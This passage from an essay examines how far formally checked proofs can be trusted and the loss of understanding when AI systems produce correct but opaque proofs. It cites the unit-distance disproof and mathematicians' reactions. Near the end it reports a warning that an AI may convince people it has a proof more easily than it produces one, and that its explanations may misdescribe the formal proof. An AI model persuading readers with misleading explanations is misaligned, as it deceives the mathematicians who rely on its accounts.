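This holds even if the faults aren't independent. The sum is only an upper limit, because a claim can be true even if its proof is invalid. Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem was invalid, for example, but the theorem is true.

Consistent axioms can prove some kinds of false claim, but they could not prove the four-colour theorem if it were false. In that case some particular map would need five colours, and a long enough calculation could prove that by trying every colouring with four. The axioms would then prove both the theorem and its negation, and so be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to the Riemann hypothesis, because if it were false, a particular number would break Robin's inequality about divisors. No single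 calculation could refute a claim such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2", so anyone relying on a proof of it would have to allow for the chance that the axioms are consistent but wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 1 in 10,000, m is 1 in 1,000 and a is 1 in a million. The sum is 0.001101, or about 1 in 900. If a new checker cuts c to 1 in 10 million, the total falls only to about 1 in 1,000. If an expert audits the definitions and cuts m to 1 in 10,000, the total falls to about 1 in 5,000. With these numbers, auditing the definitions reduces the total far more than running another checker.

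The same sum works for a traditional proof, with human readers in place of the checker. Then m is usually close to zero, because the theorem is already stated in ordinary mathematical language, but c may be much larger.

Nobody can estimate these chances well, because we don't know the error rate of any real checker or what share of the proofs it receives are valid. The value of c depends on who submits the proofs as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 invalid proofs. If half the proofs it receives are valid, only about 1 in 100,000 of those it accepts is invalid. But if an AI system keeps attempting a theorem that is too hard for it, and only 1 attempt in 100,000 is valid, about half the accepted proofs are invalid. The Lean Kernel Arena's 97 invalid proofs can't be used to estimate the error rate, because people chose them as tests and a determined attacker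 would try something else. Adding a second checker helps by an unknown amount, since the two may share a mistake.

The chance of a misstatement varies just as much. An automated score flagged about 15 per cent of the formal statements in one benchmark sample, but we can infer very little from that about a famous conjecture whose definition many experts have read. Set theorists have found no contradiction in their standard axioms in a century, which is reassuring, but there is no population of similar theories from which to calculate a failure rate. The formula is still useful for deciding which doubt to work on.

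### A difference of kind or of degree?

Even if everything works, testing a sample of cases leaves the other cases open, whereas a valid proof covers them all. This difference in kind disappears only when a tester tries every input.

In practice, proof and testing also differ in how much trust they justify, and proof doesn't always justify more. A function that has given the right answer on all 4.3 billion of its inputs may deserve more trust than a theorem accepted only by a kernel with a known soundness bug. Our confidence in the kernel is itself partly empirical.

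Tymoczko was therefore right that people who accept an unread proof depend on empirical evidence, at least once they know that checkers have had serious bugs. He was wrong to treat the computer's work as an experiment on the theorem. An experiment on the four-colour theorem would mean colouring many maps to see whether any needed a fifth colour. Gonthier's kernel instead carried out a deduction that covers every map, and we know empirically that it very probably did so correctly.

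## What is lost when nobody understands a correct proof?

In July 2026 somebody used an AI model called Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one system of polynomials can undo another. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terence Tao thought the example looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and that he wrote an explanation of it as an exercise for himself. The calculation shows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions but not why. A proof can therefore be short enough for anyone in the field to check and still not explain the result. An explanation is usually much harder to find when the proof is opaque.

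### Answers and understanding

The best-known case for understanding is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He argued that mathematicians should ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics", rather than how they prove theorems. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubt about the theorem, which people believed but still wanted to understand. He compared them to beginners who use a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

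Thurston was also defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's geometrization conjecture, about three-dimensional shapes, as an example. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had moved the discussion away from reliability and "the ultimate goal of proof in the written record". A formal proof meets that goal better than most prose does, though Jaffe and Quinn weren't defending proofs that nobody can read.

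A certified theorem is useful because people can rely on it without knowing the proof. Anyone who uses Miller's test for prime numbers needs the generalized Riemann hypothesis to be true, but doesn't need to know why it is true.

The value of learning that a statement is true or false, without understanding why, depends partly on what people believed before. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP would satisfy a reader who couldn't understand it. Most computer scientists already believe P ≠ NP, which means that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers are easy to check. A proof would change few minds, so most of its value would lie in its ideas. A disproof of something everyone believed is more useful even if nobody understands it, because people can stop trying to prove the statement.

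### What nine mathematicians learned from one proof

OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture shows what people can do with a proof once they understand it. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a short version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* on the day of the announcement. They had more than a day to work on it, because OpenAI had already asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check the proof, and he spent the following weekend thinking about variants.

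To place n points with as many pairs as possible exactly one unit apart, Erdős used a square grid, which we can treat as the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Some primes factorise further in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5,

which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Adding this number to any point moves the point by exactly one unit, so a suitably scaled grid has many unit distances if it contains many such numbers. Erdős got more of them by using more primes. The AI model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors.

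A number in one of these larger systems has f complex coordinates, and f grows with the system. To get points in the plane, we take the part of the grid inside a fixed boundary and keep one coordinate of each number. Suppose this gives at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, counting each pair twice, where A and B don't depend on f. Then

unit distances ≥ (number of points)^(log B / log A).

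If B is larger than A, the exponent is above 1 and doesn't shrink as the number of points grows, which contradicts Erdős's conjecture. For example, if A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02.

Understanding this argument showed which of its conditions mattered. The AI's proof needed a fairly large number of primes to split, and a delicate argument to ensure that they did. After reading it, Will Sawin realised that a single prime was enough, and the example in the short version uses only the prime 101. A proof checker would have accepted the original without showing that it was more complicated than necessary.

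It also led to a stronger result. The exponent 1 + c in the short version is only 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38, so n^(1+c) doesn't reach 2n until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. According to Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Sawin found a construction with an exponent of 1.014114. With that exponent, n^(1+c) reaches 2n by the time n has 22 digits.

Sawin then considered whether the method would work on other problems. One is to find the smallest number of different distances that n points can have between them. Here each useful prime improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, where N is the size of the prime. These gains seem too small to make up for the disadvantage of using larger number systems. He found a similar obstacle in the three-dimensional unit-distance problem. Knowing about these obstacles should save other people some time, and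 nobody could have learned about them from a certificate.

Understanding also gives us another way to find mistakes, including some that a checker can't detect. For example, if a file's definition of "prime" includes 1, Lean will accept the theorem that some three consecutive whole numbers are all prime. Anyone who knows that 2 divides every second number will be suspicious of that theorem at once.

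Thurston thought people are poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at sensing its weak points. His example was Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed on the strength of its main ideas long before they could check the details. They were right about the approach, but they hadn't seen from the main ideas alone the gap that Wiles then had to repair. This kind of judgement is useful alongside a formal check but can't replace one.

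Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether the unit-distance proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory was more useful in this part of geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

### Reactions to proofs that few people can read

The unit-distance proof was only a few pages long, which made it fairly easy to check. Victor Wang, another author, thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

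OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was much longer. NPR reported in September that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

In October, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that another OpenAI proof directly affected his research. The proof simplified his work but gave no clear reason why the result was true, and he said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Other mathematicians are happier about the new results. AI helped Marcus du Sautoy solve a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he thought that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Both accounts come from *FT*, Vedomosti's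 summary of a Financial Times report.

On 11 September Tao (2026) announced a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, which says that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026; full text in Digi24, *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, in Romanian). A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had found new methods, which other mathematicians would then study in lectures and discussions. An AI company that uses the problem as a benchmark can get the solution without anyone finding or studying new methods.

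Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, saying that optimising problem-solving alone was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express. In his view, open problems guide people's exploration, and what they learn from failed attempts can be worth more than the solution. TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* (2026) reports that he compared this approach to digging treasure out of an archaeological site with an excavator, which destroys the context that gave it meaning. He has also observed that problems solved by AI often lead to less follow-up work. As Chuma and colleagues describe it, the people who prompted the AI can't answer questions or give talks about the result, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow.

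Thurston had seen mathematicians leave a field in this way long before AI could prove theorems. As a young man he proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought plenty of good questions remained. He believed people left because the formidable style of his papers made the proofs hard to learn, and because there was less credit left for others to earn.

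When he moved on to three-dimensional shapes, he tried to write down how he thought about them, and sent the notes to about 1,200 people. Many recipients ran seminars on the notes, although they often complained that a section had taken three weeks to work out. This is one man's account of his own career, but it suggests that a field can survive having its big problems solved quickly if someone explains the solutions.

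The unit-distance problem attracted more interest after the AI result. Steven Senger released an unfinished attempt to improve the upper bound on the number of unit distances. He had written most of it by 2021, before getting stuck. In June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continued work on the lower bound. So AI solutions don't necessarily reduce follow-up work, at least when the proof is short and experts explain it promptly.

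The four-colour theorem still has no proof without a computer after 50 years, which suggests that understanding may not catch up with proofs that nobody can read yet. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes a more hopeful argument, that calculus worked for more than a century before mathematicians made it rigorous. Calculus is a less close comparison, because its early users lacked a rigorous justification but understood the ideas well enough to solve new problems. Readers of an opaque formal proof have the justification without that understanding.

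### Making an opaque proof readable

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wrote on Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem" (quoted by Chuma and colleagues). The shortest version of a proof isn't always the easiest to follow, as the two rewritten Riemann proofs show, though shortening a proof is an obvious way to start explaining it.

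Dividing a proof into lemmas often helps more, because a reader can use a lemma before reading its proof. Alon and colleagues built their short version around two lemmas. The first turns a grid with enough numbers of length 1 into a set of points with many unit distances, and the second produces those numbers. A geometer could check the first and leave the second to a number theorist.

The author can also choose simpler steps. OpenAI's model built its number systems in stages that each tripled the size, and Alon and colleagues couldn't tell why. They doubled it at each stage instead, which made the proof slightly easier to write down. Replacing `grind` with more specific commands in Lean has a similar purpose. New definitions can help too. Thurston pointed out that words like "group" and "manifold" replaced long technical descriptions and made it much easier for mathematicians to share ideas.

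Yu and Jia doubt that these methods will always work. A long human proof usually has a few main ideas that someone can summarise, but a machine proof may have little visible structure, and some theorems have no short proof in a given formal system. They propose giving each reader a simplified version, with limits on how much effort it takes to check and how far its meaning may differ from the original. They admit there is no standard way to measure that difference.

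It is easy to measure a proof's length or the time a computer takes to check it, but neither shows whether anyone has understood it. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, described a more promising idea that he had discussed with colleagues. Suppose that k bits of hints would let an expert reconstruct the proof in time t. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty of finding the proof is something like

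2^k + t.

For the unit-distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the complete list would be fairly short. He meant his informal measure for comparing how hard proofs are to find, but it also suggests testing an explanation by giving it to experts and seeing whether they can rebuild the proof from it.

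AI systems can write explanations too, as they did for Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, but an explanation may be wrong even if the proof is right. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also worked on the unit-distance paper, warned that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A convincing explanation could likewise describe an argument that doesn't work. It could also describe one that differs from the formal proof, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did. The theorem still holds if a checker has accepted the formal proof, but the explanation will mislead anyone who tries to use the method elsewhere.

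One safeguard is to state the explanation's main lemmas in Lean, then have the kernel check each lemma and the argument that derives the theorem from them. The reader would still have to confirm that the formal lemmas match the prose. If they match, the explanation gives a valid route to the theorem, although it may not be very enlightening. It is a better sign if readers can use the explanation to find something new, as Sawin did when he reduced the number of primes to one.

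### Software that nobody understands

Not understanding a program usually causes more trouble than not understanding a proof, because people have to keep changing programs. Suppose a company has a payroll program that works perfectly but nobody understands, and the government changes the tax rules. The program still meets its old specification, but that is no longer what the company wants. Someone has to find the right lines to change without breaking anything else. An AI system may be able to do this, but somebody still has to tell it exactly what the new program should do, which is difficult if nobody knows what the old one did in unusual cases. Thurston observed that people often have to rewrite large programs from scratch as they change the definitions the programs depend on.

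A theorem doesn't need this kind of maintenance, because it stays true when people's needs change. Its formal proof may need updating, since a new version of Lean or Mathlib can reject old code, but anyone who keeps the old version can still use it to recheck the proof.

An opaque proof is as awkward as an opaque program when a mathematician wants to prove something slightly different, such as the same result for a wider family of functions. She has to work out which parts of the proof to change. Unlike the payroll company, she has no deadline, and she can still use the original theorem while she tries.
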